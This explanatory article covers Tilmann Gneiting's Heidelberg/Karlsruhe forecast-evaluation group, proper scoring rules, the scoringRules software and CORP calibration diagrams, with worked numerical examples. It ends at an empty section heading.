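# Tilmann Gneiting's students and the Heidelberg group on forecast evaluation

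## Who belongs to Gneiting's group, and what do they count as a good forecast?

Tilmann Gneiting is a mathematician and statistician who studies how to make forecasts stated as probabilities and, above all, how to tell good ones from bad ones. He leads the Computational Statistics group at the non-profit Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies (HITS) and is a professor at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). With his students, former postdocs and regular co-authors, he has worked out much of the modern theory of forecast evaluation, and several of them have also implemented it in free software.

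A probabilistic forecast gives either a probability for an event (a 70% chance of rain tomorrow) or a whole probability distribution for a number, such as tomorrow's temperature or next year's inflation. The older habit, especially in economics, was the point forecast, a single number with no indication of how far off it might be. Fabian Krüger, an economist who later joined the group, gave a practical reason for the change in the doctoral thesis *Four Essays on Probabilistic Forecasting in Econometrics* (2013). The person who makes a forecast is often not the person who uses it, and a distribution passes on the forecaster's uncertainty along with the forecast. The "fan charts" of inflation that some central banks publish show this uncertainty. Gneiting (2013) argued more generally, in *Making and Evaluating Forecasts*, that forecasts "ought to be probabilistic in nature" because the future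 is uncertain.

Probability forecasts are harder to check than point forecasts. The error in a point forecast of temperature can be measured in degrees, but a 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on any single day.

### Scoring a probability

Krüger recalls in *Prognosen auf dem Prüfstand* that on the eve of the 2016 US presidential election, the *New York Times* gave Hillary Clinton an 85% chance of winning, the *Huffington Post* 98%, the Princeton Election Consortium more than 99% and Nate Silver 71%. She lost, so all four forecasts favored the wrong candidate, but to very different degrees.

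A scoring rule turns a probabilistic forecast and the outcome into a number, and here lower is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Clinton lost, so Silver's forecast of her victory scores 0.71², or about 0.50. The *Times* scores 0.72, the *Huffington Post* 0.96 and Princeton more than 0.98. One election cannot show who forecasts best, since anyone who had ruled out a Clinton victory would have scored a perfect 0. Evaluators therefore average scores over many events.

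Many functions could do this job, and some of them do it badly. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70% and may report any probability p. The expected Brier score is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p².

If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21 and reporting 1 gives 0.30, where lower is better. For a belief q and a report p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero only when p equals q, so no other report does as well as 0.7.

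If the score uses the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, which looks just as reasonable, the expected score becomes 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p. This falls until p reaches 1, so an honest report of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.42, worse than the 0.30 for claiming certainty. A forecaster whose pay depended on absolute error would forecast rain with certainty whenever it seemed more likely than not, and nobody could tell the 55% days from the 95% days.

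A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if only that report achieves it. The distinction matters because a rule that gives everyone the same score is also proper, but cannot be used to tell good forecasts from bad. The Brier score is strictly proper, while absolute error applied to a probability is not proper.

The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. (For a number on a continuous scale, the forecast's probability density at the outcome replaces the probability.) With natural logarithms, the forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain expects a score of 0.61 from saying 70% and 0.76 from saying 90%. Saying 100% brings an infinite expected score, because the score is infinite if the day is dry. This is the main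 practical difference from the Brier score, which never exceeds 1. In the election example, the *Huffington Post*'s Brier score is not quite twice Silver's, but its logarithmic score is more than three times his, 3.91 against 1.24.

For forecasts of a number, the group's usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Write F(x) for the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of x or less, and y for the value that occurs. Then

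CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise. At each threshold x the integrand is simply a Brier score, for the event that the outcome stays at or below x, and the integral adds these up over all thresholds. Take a forecast that puts half its probability on 2 mm of rain and half on 6 mm, and let 7 mm fall. Between 2 and 6 the squared gap is 0.25, which contributes 1. Between 6 and 7 it is 1, which contributes another 1, so the CRPS is 2 mm. The score comes in the units of the outcome, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one number it equals the absolute error. A forecaster who had named 4 mm with certainty would have scored 3 mm. Evaluators can thus compare point forecasts and full distributions on one scale.

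### Calibration and sharpness

A score ranks forecasters but does not show what is wrong with the lower-ranked ones. To find that out, the group also examines calibration and sharpness. Calibration is statistical agreement between forecast probabilities and events. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. The standard check is a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against forecast probability. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are. Walz (2024) stresses in *Statistical methods for probabilistic forecasts of real-valued outcomes* that sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone, so anyone can measure it before the outcomes are known.

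In a 2007 paper, Gneiting, Fadoua Balabdaoui and Adrian Raftery proposed the group's maxim, "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distribution subject to calibration", as quoted in lecture slides from CUSO, a Swiss university network. Krüger explains it to general readers as keeping the stated uncertainty as small as possible, but large enough to allow for the fluctuations in past data.

Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. One forecaster says 30% every day, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the townspeople tell a wet day from a dry one. A second says 90% on a third of the days and 0% on the rest, and it rains with those frequencies. These forecasts are also calibrated but much sharper, and the average Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.03. A third forecaster rounds the second one's 90% up to 100%. This makes the forecasts sharper still, but they are no longer calibrated,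 and the average score worsens slightly to 0.033. Under the maxim, forecasts should be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. A strictly proper score takes both properties into account.

Calibration is harder to define for full distributions, and Walz goes through several versions. The strictest in general use is auto-calibration, which requires that, across all the occasions when a forecaster issues the distribution F, the outcomes follow F. In symbols, F(x) = P(Y ≤ x | F) for every x, where Y is the outcome. Probabilistic calibration is a weaker requirement. It concerns the probability that each forecast gave to values at or below the one observed. Over many cases, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that, for instance, a tenth of the outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of their forecast distributions. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this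 check, so a forecaster can pass it without being auto-calibrated. It has nevertheless remained central to forecast evaluation, partly because it is easy to carry out.

### What was there already

Most of the basic tools come from outside Heidelberg. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published his score in 1950, the statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952, and James Matheson and Robert Winkler introduced the CRPS in 1976. Walz traces the check for an even spread to Philip Dawid in 1984, and auto-calibration to Alexander Tsyplakov in 2013. The maxim also has a forerunner. In 1993 the meteorologist Allan Murphy asked for forecasts that match the forecaster's judgement, correspond to the observations and inform the user. These requirements are close to propriety, calibration and sharpness. Gneiting acknowledges in his 2013 abstract that his framework builds on the "joint distribution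 approach" of Murphy and Winkler, who studied forecasts and observations as pairs of random quantities.

In 2007, Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* set out a general theory that brought the scattered scores together. Its central theorem is easiest to see for a yes-or-no event. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes the event has probability q and reports q has an expected score of q(1 − q), which is a concave curve when plotted against q. If the forecaster instead reports a fixed p whatever the belief, the expected score is a straight line in q that touches the curve at q = p and lies above it everywhere else, so the honest report has the best expected score. Every such concave curve yields a proper scoring rule in this way, and, apart from technical conditions, every proper scoring rule comes from one. John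 McCarthy had stated a version of this in 1956 and Leonard Savage another in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery proved it for forecasts over very general sets of outcomes, and their paper also gave practitioners a catalogue of rules to choose from.

Gneiting wrote both 2007 papers during his years in Seattle, before the Heidelberg group existed. HITS's *The foundations of the science of forecasting* (2023) reports that the American Mathematical Society singled out "two very highly cited 2007 papers", presumably these two, when it gave him its 2024 Ulf Grenander Prize.

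### From Seattle to Heidelberg and Karlsruhe

Gneiting took his doctorate in mathematics at Bayreuth in 1997 and spent the next twelve years at the University of Washington, rising from acting assistant professor to full professor, according to his HITS curriculum vitae. He was professor of mathematical statistics at Heidelberg University from 2009 to 2013. In 2011 the European Research Council awarded him an Advanced Grant, which ran from 2012 to 2018, for his work on probabilistic forecasts. The present group began in November 2013, when he became group leader at HITS and professor at KIT, according to HITS's *Computational Statistics (CST)*.

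Gneiting has held both posts ever since. Heidelberg University and KIT both became shareholders of HITS at the end of 2014, according to the press service idw, though the institute's main backer remains a foundation. At the beginning of 2025, Gneiting moved within KIT to a new Institute of Statistics. His selection for the Wald Memorial Award of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, which recognizes fundamental contributions to statistics or probability, was announced in March 2026. HITS's *Tilmann Gneiting* (2026) lists the two lectures that go with the award, one of them titled "Hierarchies of Calibration". Both draw on joint work with members of the group.

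The group's members call it the "Computational Statistics group" on their websites and in their thesis acknowledgements. "Heidelberg school" is a handy label, but they do not seem to use it, and it is geographically inaccurate. HITS's *Publikationen* (2014), a page the institute has kept updated, lists twelve doctorates from 2015 to 2025. Eight are from KIT in Karlsruhe, two from Heidelberg University and two from Mannheim.

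### Students and postdocs

Four of the twelve matter most here, and all four took their doctorates at KIT.

Sebastian Lerch has the longest history with Gneiting, who supervised his 2012 diploma thesis at Heidelberg University with the statistician Thordis Thorarinsdottir. They also supervised his doctorate, according to the acknowledgements in Lerch (2016), *Probabilistic forecasting and comparative model assessment, with focus on extreme events*. Lerch is now a professor in Marburg and works mainly on machine learning for weather forecasts and on post-processing, the statistical correction of a weather model's raw output.

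Alexander Jordan finished his doctorate six months later and stayed on at HITS, where he is a staff scientist. He works on the theory and software of forecast evaluation, and has also worked on stellar evolution and the odds in knockout tournaments. Johannes Resin, who received his doctorate in 2023, is now at Goethe University Frankfurt and studies calibration and the links between checking a forecast and checking a statistical model. Eva-Maria Walz finished her doctorate in 2024 and is a postdoc at HITS. She mainly studies how to turn single-number model output into probability distributions, using rainfall in tropical Africa as a test case.

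Walz names Gneiting as her advisor. The title pages of Jordan's *Facets of Forecast Evaluation* (2016) and Resin's *Model Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2023) list him as first examiner. In German mathematics the supervisor normally takes that role, so the evidence that he supervised Jordan and Resin is slightly less direct.

Krüger and Timo Dimitriadis both came to HITS from economics at the University of Konstanz, though they are often taken for Gneiting's students. Krüger completed his doctorate at Konstanz in 2013 and joined the group as a postdoc in January 2014, according to EconBiz's *Fabian Krüger*. He left for a junior professorship at Heidelberg University in October 2016 and is now professor of applied econometrics at KIT, where he works on economic forecasts and their uncertainty. His time at HITS overlapped with the last years of Lerch's and Jordan's doctorates, and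 the three wrote scoringRules, a software package for computing scores.

Dimitriadis passed his doctoral examination at Konstanz in December 2018, with Roxana Halbleib as supervisor. It is less clear when he moved to HITS. The title page of *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (Dimitriadis and Bayer, 2018) lists HITS and the University of Hohenheim as his addresses, but IDEAS, an index of economics papers, dates the last revision to September 2019, so the HITS address may have been added after the first version. He was later a junior professor in Heidelberg and is now a tenure-track professor at Goethe University Frankfurt. He works mainly on forecasting and evaluating financial risk.

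Both economists were using the group's ideas before they joined it. Krüger's thesis opens with the question of what makes a good probabilistic forecast. Dimitriadis (2018), in *Three Essays on Estimation, Forecasting and Evaluation of Financial Risk*, starts from Gneiting's 2011 result about expected shortfall, the average return on an investment's worst days. Banking regulators had recently adopted expected shortfall as a measure of risk. Gneiting showed that no error measure has its best expected value exactly when a bank reports its true expected shortfall, so Dimitriadis and his co-author estimated it jointly with a second risk measure.

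### How the practice spread

Most of these people have left HITS but keep ties to the group. HITS's *Team* page lists Lerch, Resin and Dimitriadis as visiting scientists, each with a home university elsewhere, alongside Johanna Ziegel of ETH Zurich, a frequent co-author on the mathematical side. Krüger is not on the page, but he still publishes with several people who are. There is also a second generation. Benedikt Schulz took his doctorate at KIT in 2023 with a thesis on machine learning for weather forecasts, with Gneiting as first examiner and Lerch as one of the two co-examiners. Johannes Bracher has built a group at KIT that applies the same approach to epidemics.

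The group is connected to working forecasters mainly through the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which produces global forecasts and is run jointly by many European states. Gneiting was a Fellow there from 2014 to 2020. Lerch became a Fellow in April 2024, according to HITS's *Computational Statistics*.

*Learning to forecast* (2024), by Bracher, Koster, Krüger and Lerch, describes a course in which students submit probabilistic forecasts every week for two weather variables and one financial variable, before the outcomes are known. Students who overstate their confidence find out from their own scores within weeks. KIT still lists the course, called the Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Challenge, as a master's course taught by Krüger's group in winter 2026/27.

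## How does the scoringRules package turn a forecast into a score?

The definition of the CRPS contains an integral that forecasters have to compute before they can use the score. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, write that this difficulty had limited the use of an otherwise attractive score. To address it, they built scoringRules, a free package for R, a programming language popular with statisticians. A user supplies a forecast and an outcome, and the package returns the score.

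Gneiting had previously co-written two R packages for weather ensembles that included CRPS formulas for a few distributions but accepted only their own data formats. Other packages could score simulated forecasts. For scoringRules, Jordan and colleagues collected formulas that were known but seldom used, derived some that were missing, and made them all available through similar commands.

### Formulas for named distributions

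Many statistical models issue forecasts from a standard family, such as the normal, gamma or Poisson distributions. For these, mathematicians can often solve the integral once and for all. If the forecast is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and z = (y − μ)/σ, then

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ its density. Gneiting and three co-authors derived this formula in 2005. Suppose a forecaster expects 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, and the thermometer shows 23. Then z is 1.5 and the score is 1.99 degrees.

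The package has formulas for about thirty distributions, counting variants. Some variants put positive probability on a single value, which rainfall forecasts need because many days are dry.

### Scoring a sample

Other forecasts exist only as a list of simulated outcomes, such as the members of a weather ensemble. The package gives each of the m members x₁, …, xₘ the same probability, and the CRPS becomes

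CRPS = (1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The first term is the mean distance from the members to the outcome. The second is half the mean distance between members, taken over all ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. Subtracting the second term removes the incentive forecasters would otherwise have to hide their uncertainty by putting every member at the median of what they believe.

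If a forecast has three members, 1, 2 and 4, and the outcome is 3, the members' distances to the outcome are 2, 1 and 1, with a mean of 4/3. The distances between members in the nine ordered pairs add up to 12, so their mean is also 4/3, and half of that is 2/3. The CRPS is 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3.

Comparing every member with every other is slow for large samples, since 20,000 draws make 400 million pairs. The package therefore sorts the members first. Writing x₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th smallest, it computes

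CRPS = (2/m²) Σ (x₍ᵢ₎ − y)(m·1{y < x₍ᵢ₎} − i + ½).

In the example, the three terms of the sum are 1, 1.5 and 0.5, and multiplying their total by 2/9 again gives 2/3. The number of steps now grows in proportion to m log m instead of m², so 20,000 draws take roughly 300,000 steps. Murphy reported such a formula in 1970 for a forerunner of the CRPS.

The sample formula is biased for small ensembles. Three of the nine pairs in the example pair a member with itself and have distance zero, which makes the ensemble look less spread out than the distribution it was drawn from. The formula therefore subtracts too little for spread, and an ensemble that is somewhat too narrow gets the best score on average. The "fair" CRPS corrects this by leaving out the self-pairs and dividing by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m². In the example, the second term rises from 2/3 to 1, and the score falls to 1/3.

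This correction came from outside Heidelberg. The statistician Christopher Ferro developed the general theory of fair scores, but accounts differ on where the fair CRPS first appeared. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) credits a 2008 paper by Ferro and colleagues, while *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) credits a 2013 paper by Fricker and colleagues.

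The fair version also has weaknesses. If all members but one equal the outcome, the fair CRPS is zero no matter how far off the last member is. With an outcome of 3, the ensemble 3, 3, 100 has a fair CRPS of zero, whereas the ordinary CRPS is about 10.8. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) describes an "almost fair" compromise, a weighted average of the two versions. The correction also assumes that the members are independent. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on Google DeepMind's weather model of that name, uses the ordinary formula because the model reuses the same starting conditions for several members.

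The package offers the energy score for forecasts of several quantities at once, such as growth in four successive quarters. The score has the same form as the sample formula but uses straight-line distances between points in several dimensions.

### Why the logarithmic score is harder to estimate

The logarithmic score requires the forecast's density at the outcome, and a list of draws has no density. Analysts usually estimate one by placing a small bell curve on each draw and averaging the curves. They have to choose the width of the curves, and this choice can largely determine the score if the outcome lies in the tail of the forecast. For the members 1, 2 and 4 from the earlier example and an outcome of 7, the logarithmic score is 6.5 with curves of standard deviation 1 and 19.3 with curves of standard deviation 0.5. The CRPS doesn't require a curve width, and its value here is 4.

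Bayesian models often allow a better solution. Such a model treats its parameters as uncertain, and a simulation method called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces thousands of plausible values for them. Each set of values implies a conditional forecast distribution, often a normal one. An analyst can either draw one outcome from each distribution and keep only the draws, or average the distributions. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, recommend averaging, because drawing outcomes adds "more randomness than necessary". An average of normal distributions also already has a smooth density.

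They tested this in 1,000 simulation runs with a known true forecast distribution. Under the logarithmic score, averaging only 50 conditional distributions typically came closer to the truth than estimating a density from 20,000 draws. Under the CRPS, it took 150. The method requires a known formula for the conditional distributions. For models without one, Krüger and colleagues suggest the CRPS with the plain sample formula. They proved that its result approaches the correct value as the number of draws grows, for any forecast distribution with a finite mean. Their proofs for the logarithmic score need much stricter conditions.

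Krüger and colleagues see little use for the fair correction here, because MCMC samples are large and their draws are not independent.

### Innsbruck rain and American growth

The package paper works through two cases. The first uses 4,971 forecasts of three-day rainfall in Innsbruck between 2000 and 2013, each an ensemble of 11 model runs for a period five to eight days ahead. Jordan and colleagues statistically corrected the ensembles in three ways, using a normal distribution and two with heavier tails, the logistic and Student's t, and allowed for dry periods in all three. They fitted the corrections to data up to November 2004 and tested them on data from January 2005 onward. They scored the corrected forecasts with the exact formulas and the raw ensemble with the sample formula, so all four could be compared directly. Every correction clearly improved on the raw ensemble, and the logistic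 and Student's t versions did slightly better than the normal one.

The second case compares two ways of scoring a single forecast. A Bayesian model, fitted to US data from 1947 through 2013, forecast economic growth for each quarter of 2014 with 20,000 draws. For the first quarter, the CRPS was 3.457 with averaged conditional distributions and 3.468 with the plain sample. In the other quarters, the two scores differed by 0.01 or less.

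The first-quarter gap is no larger than simulation noise. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, repeated the sample calculation and got a different value, 3.454, presumably because the simulation drew new random numbers. The sample-based logarithmic score changed more between the two runs, from 3.97 to 4.05. With this many draws, either method is good enough for the CRPS.

### The forecaster's dilemma

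People tend to judge forecasters after disasters. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were later acquitted. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use the case to introduce a statistical problem. If evaluators consider only the occasions when something extreme happened, forecasters who always predict disaster will look best.

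Lerch and colleagues simulated three forecasters. The first knows everything that can be known in advance about each outcome and reports it honestly. The second knows only the long-run distribution. The third, the "extremist", has the same information as the first but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over all cases, the mean CRPS is 0.46 for the first, 0.57 for the second and 2.05 for the extremist. When they kept only the highest 5% of outcomes, those above 1.64, the extremist had the lowest mean CRPS at 0.79, compared with 0.96 for the first and 1.48 for the second.

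This happens because extreme outcomes are partly due to chance. In this simulation, only a third of the variance is predictable. When the outcome is 2, the honest forecasts are centered on average at 0.67, or 1.33 too low, while the extremist's are centered at 3.17, or 1.17 too high. The evaluation leaves out the extremist's much larger errors on ordinary days. The effect disappears if outcomes are highly predictable.

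The same thing happened with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared models of US growth from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a flexible model, whose parameters and volatility change over time, beat a simple one, with a CRPS of 0.292 against 0.330 for forecasts of the current quarter. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, the simple model scored slightly better, 0.654 against 0.659. For inflation, the restricted scores made all four models in the study look better at forecasting a year ahead than at forecasting the current quarter, which is hard to believe.

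Selecting cases by their outcome makes even a proper score improper. If evaluators score a forecaster only on days with more than 30 mm of rain, forecasts for other days don't affect the score, so the best strategy is to predict every day, with certainty, that more than 30 mm will fall. Evaluators can safely select cases by the forecast instead, for example by examining all days with a high forecast chance of heavy rain.

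The threshold-weighted CRPS offers a way to emphasize extremes without this incentive. Matheson and Winkler proposed it in 1976, and Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan developed it in 2011. It puts a weight inside the integral:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

The weight w depends on the threshold x, not on the outcome. If w is 1 above 30 mm and 0 below, the score evaluates only the forecast probabilities of exceeding 30 mm or any higher amount, but it does so every day, wet or dry. In the simulation, with all the weight above 1.64, the honest forecaster scores 0.018, the uninformed one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

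Sam Allen, then at the University of Bern, added weighted scores to the package for forecasts given as samples. To put all the weight above a threshold, the software raises any member or outcome below the threshold to the threshold, then applies the ordinary sample formula. With a threshold of 2.5, the members 1, 2 and 4 become 2.5, 2.5 and 4. If the outcome is 3, the score is 1/3. If the outcome is 1, the score is 1/6 because the member at 4 was a false alarm, an error that an evaluation restricted to high outcomes would miss.

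Allen applied the score to the Innsbruck forecasts with a 30 mm threshold, which warning systems commonly use. The three corrected forecasts still scored almost the same, but their relative advantage over the raw ensemble grew.

Lerch and colleagues found that statistical tests based on weighted scores were often no better at detecting the superior forecast than tests based on ordinary scores. If the threshold is so high that no outcome exceeds it, the forecast that gives extremes the least probability gets the best score, even if it dangerously understates their likelihood.

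### The CRPS or the logarithmic score?

Propriety alone does not settle which score to use, because two strictly proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasts differently, as Du (2020) points out in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and one forecaster doubles the standard deviation while another halves it. The logarithmic score favors the wider forecast, while the CRPS favors the narrower one.

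Du prefers scores that are "local", meaning that they depend only on the probability or density that the forecast gave to what happened. For continuous quantities, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper score of this kind. (*Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011) uses a wider definition, under which a score may also depend on how the forecast behaves immediately around the outcome.)

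It bothers Du that the CRPS can give the better score to a forecast that ruled out what happened. Suppose one forecaster gives 1 mm and 9 mm of rain a 50% chance each, another gives 5 mm and 15 mm a 50% chance each, and 5 mm falls. The first has a CRPS of 2 and the second 2.5. Lower is better, so the first wins despite having ruled out every amount less than 4 mm from the outcome. This can happen because a forecast's CRPS is lowest when the outcome falls at its median, even if it gives the region around the median almost no probability. The logarithmic score, for which lower is also better, is infinite for the first forecaster and 0.69 for the second.

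Du gives two further arguments for the logarithmic score. First, differences in the score have a direct meaning. With logarithms to base 2, an advantage of one point means that a forecast gave, on average, twice the probability to what happened. Second, changing the scale of the outcome doesn't change the ranking of the forecasts, whereas it can under the CRPS. In one of Du's examples, one forecast has the better CRPS for wind speed and another for wind power, which depends on the cube of the speed, although the forecasts contain the same information. In the Innsbruck case, Jordan and colleagues scored the square root of rainfall, so the small differences between their three corrections might have come out differently in millimeters.

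The argument for the CRPS is that it penalizes near misses less than large ones. If 5 mm of rain falls, a forecast split evenly between 4 mm and 6 mm was surely more useful than one split evenly between 40 mm and 60 mm. The CRPS is 0.5 for the first and 40 for the second, while the logarithmic score is infinite for both. The CRPS also works directly on samples and on forecasts that combine a positive probability of exactly zero with a continuous range.

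Krüger and colleagues call the choice between the two properties "ultimately subjective". There is a strong practical case for the CRPS when forecasts exist only as samples, because the logarithmic score then depends partly on how the analyst estimates the density. When a density is available, the package can compute both scores with little extra effort, which would satisfy Du, who asks only that evaluators always include the logarithmic score.

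Scores only rank forecasts against each other, so the best-scoring model may still be bad. Calibration has to be checked separately, and Jordan and colleagues deliberately left those checks out of the package.

### Who uses it

Three other packages require *scoringRules* and five can use it optionally, according to its page in R's main software archive (Jordan, Krueger and colleagues, 2024). They include crch, which fits the kind of rainfall model used in the Innsbruck example, and mvgam and inlabru, which fit Bayesian models. This count leaves out researchers who use scoringRules in their own analyses.

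The scoringutils package, written mainly by epidemiologists in London, is one of the three that require scoringRules. It takes its scoring functions from scoringRules where they exist (Bosse 2022, *scoringutils*, software record updated in 2026). Most functions in scoringRules work on plain lists and grids of numbers, which becomes awkward when many teams forecast cases and deaths for many countries every week. scoringutils keeps track of which forecast belongs to which team, place and date, and it also scores forecasts given as a set of quantiles, the format that several epidemic forecasting projects require (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues 2022, *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*).

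A Python library, scoringrules, has almost the same name as the R package. Zanetta and Allen (2024), in the *scoringrules documentation*, say they originally aimed to reproduce the R package's functions. Allen worked on both, so the library comes partly from the same group and is not wholly independent evidence of uptake. The library also runs on PyTorch and JAX, which are widely used to train neural networks.

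## How do the group's diagnostic tools test classifiers and other machine-learning models?

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as spam and ordinary email, and many classifiers attach a probability to each answer. Analysts usually check those probabilities with a reliability diagram, which is easy to draw if a model issues only a few distinct forecasts, such as 0%, 10% and 20%. But most models issue a slightly different probability in nearly every case, and one case is too few to give a meaningful event frequency. Analysts therefore sort the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and plot the event frequency in each bin.

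A reliability diagram can depend heavily on how the forecasts are binned. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) drew the diagram for 86 daily forecasts of the chance of rain in Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The three curves were very different. The ten-bin curve had a sharp spike at a forecast of about 25%, which the other two did not support.

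### Pooling instead of binning

Their alternative, CORP, determines the bins from the data. It assumes only that a higher forecast never goes with a lower chance of the event. The analyst sorts the outcomes, coded 0 or 1, from the lowest forecast to the highest. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the analyst replaces both with their average, and repeats this with the resulting groups until the sequence never decreases. This procedure, called the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, performs isotonic regression. The diagram plots the final values against the original forecasts.

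Suppose a model forecasts probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third outcomes are in the wrong order, so they are pooled into their average, 0.5. The sequence is now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, which never decreases, so no more pooling is needed. Each flat stretch of the curve is a bin, and its height is the event frequency in that bin.

CORP stands for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and pool-adjacent-violators. "Consistent" means the curve approaches the true one as data accumulate, which a diagram with a fixed number of bins generally does not. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues with known event probabilities, CORP had a smaller mean squared error than every binning scheme tested, at every sample size.

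The algorithm dates from 1955, and machine-learning researchers had used it since 2002 to correct badly calibrated forecasts. The group made it the basis of the diagram and worked out the statistical properties of the result.

CORP diagrams also come with uncertainty bands. For a "consistency band", the software repeatedly simulates outcomes from the forecast probabilities, as if the forecasts were calibrated, and redraws the curve each time. The band covers the middle 90% of these curves at each forecast value. If the curve from the actual outcomes leaves the band, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A confidence band surrounds the estimated curve instead and shows where the true curve might lie.

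### Splitting the score

The recalibrated values also make it possible to divide a mean score into parts. Let S be the mean score of the original forecasts, S_C that of the recalibrated values, and S_R that of a constant forecast equal to the overall event frequency. Adding and subtracting S_C and S_R gives

S = (S − S_C) − (S_R − S_C) + S_R.

The first bracket is miscalibration (MCB), the amount by which recalibration improves the score. The second is discrimination (DSC), the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts beat the constant forecast. The last term is uncertainty (UNC), which depends only on the outcomes. Thus S = MCB − DSC + UNC.

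In the five-case example, the Brier score of the original forecasts is 0.17. The recalibrated values score 0.10, since only the two cases at 0.5 contribute. The event happened in three of the five cases, and a constant forecast of 0.6 scores 0.24. Miscalibration is therefore 0.17 − 0.10 = 0.07, and discrimination is 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14. Together with the constant forecast's score, they give the original Brier score, 0.07 − 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.17.

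Neither MCB nor DSC can be negative because, under any proper scoring rule, the pooled values score at least as well as any other non-decreasing function of the forecasts, including the original forecasts and a constant. Murphy split the Brier score in a similar way in 1973, but his version is exact only when forecasts take a limited set of values, so analysts still had to group continuous forecasts into bins.

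The split for Niamey shows what a score alone would hide:

| Forecast | Brier score | MCB | DSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble, uncorrected | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Past rainfall frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| ECMWF ensemble, post-processed | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Statistical model without a weather model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

A constant forecast would have scored 0.244 (UNC), and the uncorrected ensemble did worse because it was poorly calibrated. It still separated wet days from dry ones better than the post-processed version, and after recalibration it would have scored 0.200, against 0.214 for the post-processed version.

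### The problem of small samples

These recalibrated scores are optimistic because CORP fits the curve to the same outcomes it uses to evaluate the forecasts. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression always has zero calibration error on the data it was fitted to, so any chance departure from the forecast probabilities counts as miscalibration.

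With five cases the effect is large. Even if the forecasts 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are the true probabilities, MCB averages about 0.12 over the 32 possible sequences of outcomes, weighted by how likely each sequence is. The 0.07 in the example is therefore no evidence of miscalibration.

Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) constructed confidence bands for the calibration curve with a guarantee for finite samples in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*. They take each run of neighboring forecasts, count the events in it and compute a standard confidence limit for the event probability. Because the true curve never decreases, a limit for one run also restricts the curve beyond it, and the tightest limits together form the band. The 2020 paper had built its bands by resampling, which theorists have found unreliable for isotonic regression.

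With the new bands, an analyst can also conclude that a model is calibrated well enough if the whole band lies close to the diagonal. A conventional test can only reject calibration or fail to reject it, and with enough data it rejects nearly every model, however small the flaw. In an application to low birth weight, the widely used Hosmer–Lemeshow test clearly rejected a model whose band contained the diagonal throughout. The bands need at least 5,000 cases to be usefully narrow.

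To test whether two forecasters differ in miscalibration or in discrimination, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, recalibrate with a straight line instead of isotonic regression, which is prone to overfitting. A straight line, however, cannot follow a curved pattern of errors. In one of their examples, on forecasts of stock-market volatility, a model using trading data from within each day scored 1.775, much better than a standard model's 2.522, yet a common calibration test rejected the better model and passed the worse one. The better model was less well calibrated (MCB of 0.034 against 0.000) but discriminated better (DSC of 6.732 against 5.951), which the calibration test does not measure.

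### Three plots side by side

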